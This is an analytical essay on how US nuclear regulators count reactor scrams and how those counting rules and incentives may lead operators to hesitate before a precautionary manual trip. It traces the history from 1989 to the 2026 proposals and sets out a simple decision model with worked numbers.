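State utility commissions, which regulate electricity prices, had meanwhile begun to tie financial incentives to the performance of nuclear plants. Martin, Baker and Olson (1991), in *Incentive Regulation of Nuclear Power Plants by State Regulators*, counted 21 such programmes, covering 27 utilities and 60 reactors in 16 states. Many used the capacity factor, the electricity a plant produces as a share of what it could produce if it always ran at full power. If a plant fell short of its target, the owner typically had to pay part of the cost of replacement power instead of passing it on to customers.

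In 1987 the NRC's chairman told New York's commission that the agency had no objection in principle to financial incentives for better management and operation. New York had proposed rewards and penalties based on the NRC's SALP ratings, a plan it later withdrew. When Pate asked the NRC in 1989 to discourage state regulators from using indicators in harmful ways, the agency replied that it was monitoring the programmes but states had authority over electricity rates. It suggested that INPO might write to the states itself.

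A year later the commissioners approved a draft policy statement. Chilk (1990), in *Policy Statement on Economic Performance Incentive Regulation and Associated Monitoring Activities*, records that the chairman, Kenneth Carr, thought it unnecessary at the time but agreed to publish it for comment. The final statement appeared on 24 July 1991, according to an NRC policy list. The text that staff sent the commissioners for approval in May 1991 is on file with an unrelated memo, John Martin's *Status of Staff Actions Related to the Diagnostic Evaluation at Palo Verde* (1990).

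In that text the NRC expressed concern that an owner might "hurry work, take short cuts, or delay a shutdown for maintenance" to meet a target. It also warned that undue emphasis on performance indicators could lead an owner to improve the scores by inappropriate means without fixing the underlying faults. Pate had told the agency something similar about its own indicators.

The NRC objected to two features. The first was a sharp threshold, where narrowly missing a target costs the owner a large sum. New Jersey's original programme had one. The state imposed no penalty while a utility's reactors averaged a capacity factor between 60 and 80 percent, but below 60 percent it calculated the penalty from a target of 70. A utility at 60 percent paid nothing, while one at 59 percent paid a share of the replacement cost for all 11 points below the target. Near that threshold, a few days' shutdown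 could cost far more than the same shutdown at another time. In 1990 New Jersey began charging only for the shortfall below a new penalty-free zone.

The second feature was a short measuring period, which encourages managers to focus on the immediate target at the expense of long-term reliability. The NRC suggested a rolling average over three or four years and a reasonably broad "null zone" in which the owner neither gains nor loses. Under such a plan, one precautionary shutdown would rarely determine whether the owner gained or lost.

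The industry agreed with the warning. The Nuclear Management and Resources Council (NUMARC, 1990), which represented every US nuclear utility in regulatory matters, commented on the draft that tying money to an indicator could influence the people able to affect it. If applied badly, NUMARC said, the practice could lead plant staff to make non-conservative decisions. It asked for graduated formulas and a neutral band around the target.

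A programme at the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts shows how such incentives could conflict. In November 1989, the month after the NRC described how plants manipulated maintenance measures, state regulators accepted a settlement that tied money to five indicators, including Pilgrim's maintenance backlog and automatic scrams. The plant's owner, Boston Edison, could earn up to $300,000 or lose up to $600,000 a year on each indicator. It would also lose $1 million for each percentage point by which the capacity factor fell below 60 percent.

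A precautionary manual trip at Pilgrim would not have counted as an automatic scram. But if the reactor then stayed shut down for two days, it would have lost about 0.55 percentage points of its annual capacity factor. If the factor was already below 60 percent, that loss would have cost Boston Edison about $550,000, nearly as much as the maximum penalty on the scram indicator. Between 60 and 76 percent, it would have cost the company nothing under this part of the settlement. So the incentive to keep running depended on how well the plant had performed earlier in the year.

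Most of the state commissions that commented on the draft denied that rational incentive programmes harmed safety, and many said they used none of the features that worried the NRC. New Jersey's utilities had testified in 1989 that the state's standards had no measurable adverse effect on safe operation. Like INPO, the NRC based its warning on reasoning about incentives. It believed the programmes had little influence on safety, though Martin, Baker and Olson note that it had made no detailed analysis.

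The NRC's scram indicator, in use since 2000, has the short measuring period and sharp threshold that the agency criticised in 1991. Its wide Green band works much like a null zone, but a plant with three recent scrams would leave that band if it made a precautionary trip.

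## What happened when the regulator tested a different count?

In 2000 the NRC introduced a scram indicator that counted manual scrams, which its earlier programme had left out so that operators would not hesitate to start one. The industry objected, and from October 2000 to March 2001 the NRC tested a replacement that counted "unplanned reactor shutdowns" instead. The agency concluded that the new count would miss some scrams and would still give operators a reason to hesitate, so it kept the 2000 indicator. The test could not show whether operators were hesitating.

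### Why the dispute returned in 2000

Senior NRC and industry managers discussed the problem on 28 March 2000, five days before the new oversight process began. Some industry representatives argued that counting manual scrams could lead operators to make a less cautious decision when an event called for a manual scram. The NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000), the notice that announced the test, also records their concern that the count "could send the wrong message" to managers and operators.

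INPO had made the same argument in the 1980s. It mattered more now because the new indicator had fixed thresholds, so one manual scram could move a plant into a worse band.

Plant owners would have benefited from a count that left out manual scrams, because it would have lowered their figures. But the industry's proposed replacement still included manual scrams.

### What the industry proposed to count

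The proposal defined an unplanned reactor shutdown as one made in response to abnormal conditions by any means of stopping the chain reaction, such as inserting the control rods, adding boron (an element that absorbs neutrons) or opening the electrical breakers that trip the reactor. A shutdown counted only if the reactor reached a shutdown state within 15 minutes of the first such step. The formula still gave a rate per 7,000 critical hours, and the NRC expected to keep the same thresholds.

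The table compares how the two counts would treat four responses to a fault.

| What the crew does | Existing scram count | Proposed shutdown count |
|---|---|---|
| Trips the reactor by hand from full power | Counts | Counts |
| Inserts the rods without a trip and reaches shutdown in 12 minutes | Does not count | Counts |
| Lowers power for 20 minutes, then trips by hand at half power | Counts | Unclear |
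| Keeps the reactor running until the fault clears | Does not count | Does not count |

It is unclear whether the late trip at half power would count. The definition set a 15-minute limit, but a note beneath it included any trip that owners had to report to the NRC under a separate federal rule.

The industry probably dropped the word "scram" to take attention away from the manual trip and the stigma that INPO had described. Under the broader count, a crew that had decided to shut down quickly would gain nothing by using another fast method instead of a trip.

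But the new name would not have helped a crew still deciding whether to shut down, because a manual trip would still have added one to the count, while keeping the reactor running would have added nothing.

### The five criteria and the results

According to the notice, the owners of 21 reactors at 12 stations volunteered for the test, although the NRC's later report refers to 13 pilot plants. A working group of NRC staff, Nuclear Energy Institute managers and senior industry representatives assessed the results, so the industry helped to judge its own proposal. The NRC (2002) reported the outcome under five criteria:

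1. **Differences in the data.** The pilot plants reported the same eight scrams under both counts. NRC staff also reviewed the 92 scrams that US plants had reported in 2000 and judged that owners would probably not have reported 13 of them under the new count.
2. **Agreement with past experience.** The test included a companion count of shutdowns in which a plant lost its normal means of removing heat. Past rates suggested 2.42 such events at the pilot plants in six months, and the owners reported two. They had reported neither under the existing guidance, although both should have counted there as well.
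3. **Ease of accurate reporting.** A simple clarification would have recovered six of the 13 missing scrams. The working group tried to write one for the other seven and failed.
4. **Unintended consequences.** The NRC found no improvement, because an operator could still avoid a "hit" on the indicator by not starting a manual scram.
5. **Reporting burden.** The test showed no increase, but the rules needed two clarifications, and the more complex one might have required owners to consult NRC staff more often.

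The eight identical scrams are weak evidence of how complete the new count was. If it missed 14 percent of scrams at random, it would have had about a 30 percent chance of including all eight. The review of 92 scrams is better evidence, although it depended on the staff's judgement of how owners would have applied the new rules.

Even with the simple clarification, the new count would have missed seven scrams, or about 8 percent of the year's total. An error of that size would hardly affect the industry's overall trend, but one missed scram could give a single plant a Green rating instead of a White one.

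### What the test could not show

The NRC reached its conclusion about unintended consequences by reasoning, not by observing operators. During the test, it kept scoring the pilot plants on the existing indicator and applied no thresholds to the new figures. Operators at the pilot plants therefore had the same reason to avoid a manual scram as operators elsewhere. Even if the new count would have changed operators' decisions, the NRC could not have learned this from the test.

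The NRC's reasoning was sound on one point, since two counts that both include manual trips give a crew much the same reason to avoid one. The NRC also said the replacement would probably increase unintended consequences, but it did not explain how. One possibility is that a crew could have kept a shutdown out of the count by taking 16 minutes instead of 14, because the limit was 15.

The industry had claimed that counting manual scrams could make operators hesitate, and that its own count would reduce the problem. The NRC's argument was a good reason to reject the replacement, but it undermines only the second claim. If operators were hesitating under the old count, they would presumably have kept hesitating under either one.

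The NRC also didn't test the more obvious alternative, which was to leave out manual scrams as its earlier programme had. That would have removed the direct penalty for a manual trip, but it would also have hidden some of the faults that lead to one. In its current explanation of the indicators, the NRC still mentions the industry's concern. It responds that the replacement would have missed scrams and complicated reporting, which doesn't address whether operators hesitate to trip a reactor manually.

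The NRC could have tested the concern directly by not counting manual scrams at some plants and comparing how soon crews there and at other plants tripped their reactors in similar events. That would have taken many plants and probably several years, because the whole country had only 92 scrams in 2000.

### Scrams that lose normal cooling

The test's only lasting result was a clearer definition of a second indicator, scrams with loss of normal heat removal. After an ordinary scram, steam can bypass the turbine and flow to the condenser, which turns it back into feedwater. The indicator counted scrams in which a plant lost this route and had to remove heat in other ways.

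Under the test's definition, a plant lost the route if all main feedwater flow stopped, the condenser lost its vacuum, valves closed in every main steam line, or the bypass valves failed to control the reactor's pressure. The route still counted as available if the operators could have used it but chose not to.

Under the definition, an event counted if the crew closed the steam valves to isolate a steam leak, but not if they closed them to slow the reactor's cooling and could reopen them. A crew could therefore add to its plant's count by taking a sensible protective step.

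The indicator covered three years of operation. It continued to raise formal questions about what counted, and the NRC and the industry set up a task force in late 2004 to revise it. Riti adds that there were also concerns about its effect on operators' decisions. In July 2007 the NRC replaced it with one called unplanned scrams with complications.

### What makes a scram complicated

The new indicator counts manual and automatic scrams alike, but only if at least one of six conditions makes recovery harder:

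- The crew has trouble stopping the chain reaction or keeping it under control.
- In a boiling water reactor, the crew has trouble controlling pressure. In a pressurized water reactor, the turbine fails to trip and may continue to draw steam.
- An emergency bus, which distributes electricity to safety equipment, loses power.
- The plant's emergency systems start injecting cooling water.
- The main feedwater supply becomes unavailable.
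- The crew has to use emergency procedures to deal with a complicated scram.

When the NRC (2007) announced the change, it explained that one condition is enough for a scram to count as complicated. Two complicated scrams within 12 months bring extra oversight. The indicator has no Yellow or Red band because the NRC could not link it directly to a level of accident risk.

Before adopting the indicator, the NRC checked it against past events. Where the agency had enough information to tell, the conditions identified every scram from 2003 to mid-2004 that it had classed as a possible step towards an accident, and every scram from 2005 to mid-2006 that had prompted a special inspection. When the NRC applied the conditions to industry data from 1995 to 2000, about 5 percent of plants would have been White.

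A precautionary trip that goes smoothly adds nothing to this count. Tripping early may even help a plant's score. If a feedwater pump is failing, for example, a crew that shuts the reactor down promptly may keep some feedwater flowing instead of losing it all. But the early trip still adds one to the main scram indicator, so the 2007 change did not remove the industry's original concern.

### The 2026 proposal to abolish the indicator

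In April 2026 the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC to abolish the complications indicator. In the proposal, Riti argues that this indicator adds no events to the NRC's records, since the main indicator already counts every unplanned scram and inspectors follow up each one. The threshold for a White rating came from comparing plants with one another, not from risk models. The rules also cause frequent disputes. Owners had submitted eight formal questions about all the indicators since 2022, and four of them concerned this one.

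Riti also argues that the conditions do not suit every reactor design. In the AP1000, a newer type with passive safety systems, some of the conditions can class a scram as complicated without reflecting how serious it was.

The argument about duplication is only partly convincing. The NRC learns of these scrams in other ways, but the main indicator counts a smooth precautionary trip the same as a scram in which the plant loses its feedwater. Without the complications indicator, the public scores would no longer show the difference, and anyone looking for it would have to read the inspection and event reports.

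In 2000, industry representatives objected that the main indicator included manual scrams. In the 2026 proposal, the Nuclear Energy Institute cites the main indicator's coverage of both manual and automatic scrams as a reason to drop the other indicator. The proposal does not ask the NRC to change the main indicator, but this does not mean that the industry now considers it harmless.

### The NRC's response and the wider review

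The NRC acknowledged at a public meeting on 23 April 2026 that it had received the proposal, according to Benney's *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting* (2026). The NRC's *ROP Task Force FAQ/Whitepaper Log* (2026), dated the same day, lists the proposal as "Under Review". A separate request to adapt the indicator for the two AP1000 reactors at Vogtle in Georgia was waiting for that review. The NRC's *ROP Bi-Monthly* (2026) lists the status of the agency's pending proposals on the agenda for another public meeting on 23 July.

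At the April meeting, the NRC also considered a proposal from the Nuclear Energy Institute to abolish the Mitigating System Performance Index, which tracks the condition of important safety systems. If the agency accepted both proposals, the main scram count would be a larger share of the remaining indicators.

The NRC had originally planned a broader change. According to King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, the staff began a review of reactor oversight with the indicators, hoping that a new set would cover more of each plant's performance and reduce the need for inspections. They soon decided that a complete revision would not bring these benefits, partly because the industry said the NRC already had access to the plant data it needed. The staff instead planned to review individual indicators case by case from January 2026.

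The agency then concentrated on inspections, and on 25 March 2026 the commissioners voted for a smaller routine programme. Together with earlier changes and proposed cuts to security inspections, the smaller programme reduces routine inspection hours by 38 percent, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

Scram counts were part of the case for these cuts. King reports that the yearly average since 2020 was roughly half that of the first five years of the oversight process, despite a slight recent rise. King describes scram data as objective and generally not open to interpretation. People can usually agree on whether a reactor has tripped, but the total depends partly on how willing operators are to trip the reactor.

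King's other evidence suggests that much of the improvement is real. Accident precursors, which are events or equipment faults that bring a plant closer to core damage, fell by about 60 percent over 25 years. Hesitation to shut down would not explain that fall by itself, because a late shutdown is more likely to make an event worse. But the precursor and scram counts overlap, since some precursors are reactor trips.

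The commissioners have told the staff to assess the combined effect of the oversight changes, with completion planned for December 2028. The staff will then consider whether the NRC needs to update its agreement with INPO.

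## How does each counting rule change an operator's decision?

Counting manual scrams gives an operator in doubt a reason to wait, especially when the automatic system is unlikely to trip the reactor anyway. Counting only automatic scrams gives the operator a reason to trip early, sometimes earlier than safety requires. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how large these effects could be and what they depend on. It does not describe how crews think.

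### Trip now or wait

Suppose an operator suspects trouble, and the reactor has not reached any automatic limit. The operator can trip it now or wait. The choice depends on five quantities:

- q is the chance that the reactor trips automatically if the operator waits.
- C is the cost of a shutdown, including lost electricity, wear on the plant and the small risk that every scram carries.
- h is the chance that waiting does harm.
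- H is the size of that harm.
- k is the penalty for each counted scram, such as extra inspection or a smaller bonus.

Tripping now costs C, plus k if the rule counts manual scrams. Waiting leads to a shutdown only with probability q, so its expected cost is qC + hH, plus qk if the rule counts automatic scrams. The operator should trip when tripping has the lower expected cost.

With no count, tripping has the lower expected loss when C < qC + hH, or equivalently when hH > (1−q)C. The factor (1−q) appears because the reactor might have shut down anyway, so the operator's trip adds a shutdown only in the remaining cases. If the rule counts both kinds of scram, the loss from each shutdown rises from C to C + k, and tripping is better only when hH > (1−q)(C + k).

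The table gives the condition for each rule and how likely harm has to be before tripping is worthwhile, assuming a loss of 1 from a shutdown, 2 from the penalty and 100 from the harm.

| Scrams counted | Trip if hH is greater than | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1−q)C | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Manual and automatic | (1−q)(C+k) | 2.7% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Automatic only | (1−q)C − qk | 0.7% | always trip | always trip |
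| Manual only | (1−q)C + k | 2.9% | 2.5% | 2.1% |

Suppose an operator sees a 1 percent chance of harm and an even chance of an automatic trip. If scrams aren't counted, the expected loss is 1 for tripping and 1.5 for waiting, so the operator should trip. If the rule counts both kinds of scram, the expected loss is 3 for tripping and 2.5 for waiting, so waiting is better for the operator even though the reactor is in the same condition.

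### Why counting both matters most when the instruments see nothing

Counting both kinds of scram raises the required value of hH by (1−q)k. With these numbers, the chance of harm needed to justify a trip rises by 1.8 percentage points when q is 0.1 and by 0.2 points when q is 0.9. The increase is smaller when q is high because an automatic trip is then nearly certain, so the plant will probably record a scram even if the operator waits.

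This is unfortunate, because precautionary trips are most valuable when the automatic system is unlikely to act. If the protection system doesn't monitor anything the trouble affects, q is low, and the operator may be the only one who can stop the reactor in time.

Counting both multiplies the required chance of harm by (C+k)/C, which is three in this example, regardless of q or H. If the harm were 10,000 times the cost of a shutdown instead of 100 times, the required chance at q = 0.5 would still triple, from 0.005 percent to 0.015 percent.

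When the possible harm is that large, the penalty changes the best decision only for a very narrow range of doubts, and most doubts will fall outside it. But nobody in a control room can distinguish a 0.005 percent chance from a 0.015 percent chance, so an operator may give more weight to the consequence that is easy to see, which is one more scram on the plant's record. The range is also wider when waiting risks a lesser harm than a damaged core, such as a wrecked pump.

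### What counting only automatic scrams encourages

If only automatic scrams count, a manual trip avoids the risk of a penalty. With these numbers, tripping is the better choice whenever q is above one third, even if waiting could do no harm. In general, tripping is better when q exceeds C/(C+k), so a larger penalty k makes early trips the better choice over a wider range of q.

The rule therefore errs towards caution, but the first of its two drawbacks is unnecessary shutdowns. If q = 0.5 and waiting poses no danger, half of the operator's early trips would stop a reactor that would have recovered.

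The other drawback is that the count no longer shows how often something upsets the plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives an example in the guide to its worldwide reactor database, in which a main feedwater pump stops at full power. The operators try to restart it and reduce power, but they can't maintain the water level, so they scram the reactor by hand before the level reaches the limit for an automatic scram. The automatic scram rate does not include this scram. A cautious crew should act this way, but a crew that cared only about its score would do the same.

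The IAEA also gives the example of a plant with two automatic and four manual scrams in 6,566 critical hours. Its automatic rate is 2.1 per 7,000 critical hours, which would be Green on the NRC's scale, and its total rate is 6.4, which would be Yellow. A reader could not tell from the automatic rate alone whether the plant had two or six disturbances that year.

Leaving out manual scrams also does not address Zack Pate's 1989 warning about technicians. A technician who sets a trip instrument slightly less cautiously lowers q, which lowers the expected number of automatic scrams. This improves the plant's score whether the rule counts only automatic scrams or both kinds. INPO's automatic-only rule therefore avoided penalizing manual scrams but still rewarded less cautious instrument settings.

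Counting only manual scrams would be the worst rule for precautionary trips. The operator would incur the full penalty for tripping the reactor manually and none for waiting for an automatic trip. Even when an automatic trip is 90 percent likely, the chance of harm would have to reach 2.1 percent for the operator to choose a manual trip, compared with 0.1 percent with no count. This rule would make little sense for reactors, but the same incentive arises wherever a measure counts people's interventions and not what happens when they don't intervene.

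### How the penalty grows near a threshold

So far k has been fixed, but under the NRC's system k depends on how close the plant is to the scram that would turn its indicator White. That is usually the fourth scram in four quarters.

Suppose that turning White costs the owner as much as ten shutdowns, and that the plant averages 0.5 further scrams, occurring at random, while its earlier ones still count. One more scram now makes the difference between Green and White only if exactly enough others follow to bring the plant to the threshold. The expected penalty, measured in shutdowns, is ten times the probability that this happens. The table shows the result when the rule counts both kinds of scram and q is 0.5.

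| Scrams already on record | Chance that one more makes the difference | Expected penalty k | Chance of harm needed to justify a trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 0.13 | 0.56% |
| 1 | 7.6% | 0.76 | 0.88% |
| 2 | 30% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 61% | 6.1 | 3.5% |

At a plant with a clean record, the count barely affects the decision, since the chance of harm required to justify a manual trip would be 0.5 percent without it. At a plant with three recent scrams, the required chance is seven times as high. Once the plant has turned White, the penalty for another scram drops again until the plant gets close to Yellow.

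Most American plants have no scram or only one on record, so the model predicts little hesitation across most of the industry. It predicts more at the few plants with two or three, which are also likely to have the most equipment trouble. Crews there have more occasions to doubt their equipment and a stronger reason to delay a manual trip.

### Who uses each rule

The NRC counts manual and automatic scrams equally. Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission, in *The Thresholds of Performance Indicator*, lists the same rule and the same thresholds of 3, 6 and 25 scrams per 7,000 critical hours.

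The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) counts only automatic trips in its reactor trip rate. On its reporting form, *Reactor Trip Rate (RTR)* (2024), owners enter the number of automatic shutdown-system trips for each reactor. A note on the form defines the rate as "total unplanned reactor trips" over four quarters, multiplied by 7,000 and divided by critical hours. That wording could include manual trips, but the form has no place to enter them, and an older version of the form includes the word "automatic" in the formula.

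Canadian owners still report manual trips on a separate CNSC form, *Number of Unplanned Transients*, where they give the date of each trip, the reactor's power beforehand and whether the trip was automatic or manual. The regulator can therefore see the manual trips that the trip rate leaves out, and those trips may still carry some penalty, depending on what the regulator does with the form.

The international indicators that the industry agreed on in 1989 also counted only automatic scrams. INPO had developed the ten indicators with UNIPEDE, an international association of electricity producers. Taylor includes INPO's list, which ranged from fuel reliability to lost-time accidents. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) adopted the list as a first draft of its own indicators at its first governing board meeting in May 1989.

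The IAEA calculates both rates, which it calls UA7 for automatic scrams and US7 for all scrams. UA7 leaves out manual scrams because, it says, "operator initiated scrams and actions to protect equipment should not be discouraged". The exclusion also covers some automatic scrams. If operators shut down the turbine to keep it from spinning too fast, the reactor may then scram automatically. The IAEA treats that scram as manual if the operators clearly made a conscious decision to protect equipment or limit the disturbance. Without this exception, operators would risk a penalty for protecting the turbine. But someone has to judge afterwards what the operators intended, and the plant's UA7 rate is lower if the scram counts as manual.

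### What WANO counts today

WANO appears to have moved towards counting all scrams, although the available evidence does not settle the exact definition. The older figures in Nuclear Engineering International covered only automatic scrams. Nuclear News' *WANO/INPO 2012 data show reduced radiation exposure* (2013) uses figures compiled jointly by WANO and INPO and charts the total of manual and automatic scrams at US plants, which was 62 in 2012.

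In November 2019, Robert Willard, then INPO's president, told a Senate committee that WANO's overall index combined 12 areas of safety and reliability, including "unplanned scrams", in testimony that NEI quotes. He did not limit the phrase to automatic scrams. But INPO had told the NRC that January that most US plants had no automatic scrams in a year, so the industry was still using the automatic-only count for some purposes.

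If WANO did add manual scrams, one likely reason is the weakness that the IAEA's example shows. As automatic scrams became rare, manual ones made up more of the evidence about a plant's equipment, so a count without them would have missed much of what WANO wanted to know. WANO would then have accepted some pressure on operators to avoid manual trips in exchange for a fuller record.

A scram may now matter less to a plant's standing with WANO than it once did. *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*, from World Nuclear News, reports that the association collects about 60 indicators from every reactor each quarter. Naoki Chigusa, WANO's chief executive, described them as generally "leading information", meaning early signs of decline, such as a growing maintenance backlog. With so many measures, one precautionary trip should affect the overall judgement less, so k should be smaller.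 But a larger set of measures can cause other distortions, as pressure over maintenance backlogs did in the 1980s.

### How much evidence an operator demands

The model assumes the operator knows h, but in practice the operator has to infer it from gauges, alarms and colleagues' reports. Signal detection theory describes how people and machines make decisions from uncertain evidence like this.

An operator can make two kinds of error. A miss is waiting when the reactor is in real trouble, and a false alarm is tripping it when it is not. How often each occurs depends on sensitivity, which is how well the evidence separates real trouble from harmless oddities, and on the operator's criterion, which is how strong the evidence has to be before the operator acts. Better instruments or training can improve sensitivity.

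A penalty for scrams changes only the criterion. Suppose one doubtful situation in a thousand is real trouble, in which waiting would do harm, and q is 0.5. If scrams aren't counted, the operator should trip once the chance of trouble reaches 0.5 percent. The gauge readings reach that threshold when they are about five times as likely in real trouble as in a harmless situation. If the rule counts both kinds of scram, they have to be about 15 times as likely.

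The effect on errors depends on sensitivity. Suppose the readings in harmless situations and in real trouble follow two bell curves of equal width, with their centres three standard deviations apart. Under the stricter criterion, the operator trips the reactor in 72 percent of cases of real trouble instead of 83 percent, and in 0.8 percent of harmless situations instead of 2.1 percent.

Because harmless situations are much more common than real troubles, the number of manual trips falls by about 60 percent. A manager looking at that number would see a large improvement. But misses rise from 17 to 28 in every hundred real troubles, and many of them may go unnoticed because an automatic trip or good luck prevents an accident.

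Better instruments or training could reduce both false alarms and misses, which would make a plant safer and lower its scram count. Requiring more evidence before operators trip the reactor also lowers the count, but it increases misses while reducing false alarms.

### Rewarding one task among several

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines how to pay someone who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. In its model, the employer offers a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured results. A bonus for one task makes the employee work harder at it and give less attention to the others. The harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the bonus should be. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even when the employer has a good measure of one task.

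Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave students answers to a statewide test to raise her performance rating.

A reactor's staff are measured on preventing disturbances but not on stopping the reactor when in doubt. These two tasks compete for attention less than a teacher's do, since good maintenance doesn't make an operator less ready to trip the reactor. But an operator can improve the measured result directly by withholding a trip, which is more like giving students the answers than skipping a lesson on writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows for such cases, because a measure in it can respond to actions the employer does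 not want, such as manipulating the accounts.

The model gives a second reason for weak incentives, which is luck. Employees who dislike risk have to be compensated for a bonus that depends partly on chance. Holmstrom and Milgrom put the cost of that risk, for a single measure, at

½ × r × α² × σ²

where r is the employee's aversion to risk, α is the strength of the bonus and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. Doubling the bonus makes this cost four times as large.

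Scrams are so rare that chance strongly affects the counts. If every plant were equally good and had scrams at random, averaging 0.5 a year, about 61 percent would have none in a given year, 30 percent would have one and 9 percent would have two or more. Ranking those plants by one year's scrams would reflect only luck. For this reason, the IAEA uses three-year figures to compare individual reactors.

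Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by reducing the reward for whatever competes with it. Rewarding operators directly for precautionary trips is difficult, since a bonus for each one would encourage needless shutdowns. Leaving manual scrams out of the count takes the second approach by removing the reward for not tripping.

They also conclude that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with stronger incentives for the first. At a nuclear plant, this might mean giving a scram target to maintenance managers but not to control room staff. INPO's practice of discussing indicators mainly with senior executives had a similar purpose. But the separation between maintenance and the control room would be incomplete, because maintenance staff also calibrate the instruments that trip the reactor.

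### What the model leaves out

Written procedures require a manual scram in many conditions, and crews train for those conditions, so operators do not choose between tripping and waiting by weighing the consequences alone. The model applies mainly where the procedures leave room for judgement, or where a crew is unsure whether the reactor has met the conditions for a trip.

Training and professional duty also make waiting uncomfortable. If d measures this discomfort, an operator facing a count of both kinds of scram should trip when hH + d exceeds (1−q)(C+k). A d of (1−q)k would cancel the effect of the count. In the numerical example, this value is 0.2 when an automatic trip is 90 percent likely, but 1.8, nearly twice the cost of a shutdown, when it is 10 percent likely. The NRC also looked for operators who had tripped too late, which would raise d. A well-trained crew might therefore not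 hesitate despite the penalty, but the model cannot show how many crews would behave this way.

Operators and owners also face different costs. The owner pays for an accident, but people outside the plant would suffer much of the harm. If an operator considered only half of H, the chance of harm needed to justify a trip would double even if scrams were not counted. The company also bears the penalty for a scram first. If the operator felt the full cost of a shutdown but only a tenth of the penalty, then at q = 0.5, counting both kinds of scram would raise the required chance from 0.5 percent to 0.6 percent instead of 1.5 percent.

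A crew also has more than two choices. It can reduce power while it investigates, call in an engineer, or prepare to trip the reactor if one more reading changes. These steps may lower the chances of both harm and an automatic scram, so some of the waiting that the model treats as a gamble would be sensible.

Managers who feel the full penalty can influence the control room without mentioning scrams. They decide how many people are on shift, when to repair a doubtful valve and what questions a crew must answer after a trip. They also approve the procedures that define when a manual scram is required. If crews face harsher questions after a needless trip than after a late one, an operator may learn to wait, even if he or she has never seen the plant's scram rate.

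## Is there evidence that operators hold back?

Operators have sometimes kept a reactor running when they should have tripped it, but investigators of the best-known cases did not blame a scram count. About 40 percent of US scrams since 2011 have been manual, so crews do not avoid manual scrams altogether. The best-documented failure to trip a reactor happened at Grand Gulf in June 2016. The plant's reviewers attributed it mainly to misjudgement and weak training, but they also found that operators had come to see avoiding a manual scram as a success.

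### Why withheld trips are hard to find

When an operator decides against a trip and the trouble clears, the plant has no scram to report. The decision usually comes to light only if the reactor later trips automatically or inspectors examine the event.

Inspectors found one such decision when they reviewed a crew's response to a feedwater disturbance on 7 July 2003. Procedures required a manual scram if high-level alarms sounded together on two of the plant's moisture separators, which remove water from the turbine's steam. The operators did not follow that procedure. The NRC recorded a violation and rated it Green, but did not formally cite the plant.

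Such cases are a poor guide to how often crews hold back. Suppose crews across the country wrongly withheld ten trips a year, and the fault cleared by itself in nine of those cases. The tenth would appear as one of about 25 automatic scrams that year, and someone would have to read the event report closely to see that the crew had had time to act.

The records also show little about motive. The instruments record the same power levels whether an operator waited because the reactor seemed safe or because the plant already had three scrams. Investigators have to ask the operator, who has little reason to admit to worrying about the count.

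### How many scrams are manual

NukeWorker, a website for nuclear workers, compiles *Operating Reactor Scrams* from NRC reports. The tally lists 779 scrams between January 2011 and 10 November 2026. Operators started 315 of them, or 40 percent, and protection systems started the other 464.

The NRC keeps its own database for the same period. Its staff build the database by reading each event report and considering whether the reactor was critical, whether the plant had planned the shutdown and whether the shutdown was a response to degraded conditions. They warn that the scrams in the database do not exactly match those that count towards the indicator.

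Other sources give similar yearly totals. Quinn and colleagues found 383 trips in the five and a half years from January 2007, or about 70 a year, and the industry's own total for 2012 was 62. The NukeWorker tally's highest yearly total is 69, in 2013. These comparisons support the total but not the split between manual and automatic scrams. The 96 trips that Quinn and colleagues examined closely can't confirm the split, because they were not a random sample and included some in which operators had already taken manual control of equipment.

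American crews have therefore made about 20 manual scrams a year. That would be hard to explain if they were extremely reluctant to scram manually, but it is little evidence for or against a milder reluctance. Many manual scrams follow a direct instruction in a procedure or come just before an automatic trip. Suppose only one in ten is precautionary. If crews withheld half of those, the manual share would fall from 40 percent to about 39. In a sample of 779 scrams, chance could easily move the share by three points, so that drop would be too small to detect.

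The tally starts too late to compare the manual share before and after April 2000, when manual scrams first counted against fixed thresholds, and that comparison would have the same weakness. US plants had 92 scrams in 2000, so three years on each side would provide roughly 300 scrams per period. The manual share would have to fall from 40 to about 32 percent before chance became an unlikely explanation. A drop that large would require crews to withhold about three in ten of all their manual scrams, not just of the precautionary ones.

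The manual share of scrams can rise even if operators have not become more cautious, because better equipment reduces automatic trips. Quinn and colleagues suggested backup electronics for feedwater valves. They also suggested testing protection systems less often, because most trips that began in those systems happened during maintenance or tests. Suppose a group of plants has 60 automatic and 40 manual scrams a year, and repairs eliminate 20 of the automatic ones. The manual share rises from 40 to 50 percent although operators behave as before. Even if operators also withheld ten manual trips, and none of those reactors tripped automatically, the share would be 43 percent, still higher than at the start.

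### Slow trips before manual scrams counted

New procedures can also raise the share of scrams that are manual. In March 1988, power at the LaSalle plant in Illinois oscillated until the reactor tripped automatically. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the NRC then made owners of boiling water reactors change their procedures so that crews would promptly shut down a reactor if its power swung by 10 percent or more. A crew that follows this rule adds a manual scram to the total without exercising much judgement.

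In 1994, marsh grass clogged the cooling-water intake at Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey. The operators cut power quickly but let the reactor cool too much. To warm it up, they withdrew control rods for about 55 seconds, until the reactor tripped automatically. A later review by Entergy, Grand Gulf's operator, quotes an analysis of the event and appears in the NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Task Force FAQ Log* (2017). The analysts concluded that the crew had not properly balanced "efforts to keep the plant on-line" against recognising when those efforts were no longer reasonable. After the event, INPO advised operators to start a manual scram "without hesitation" when conditions were uncertain or worsening.

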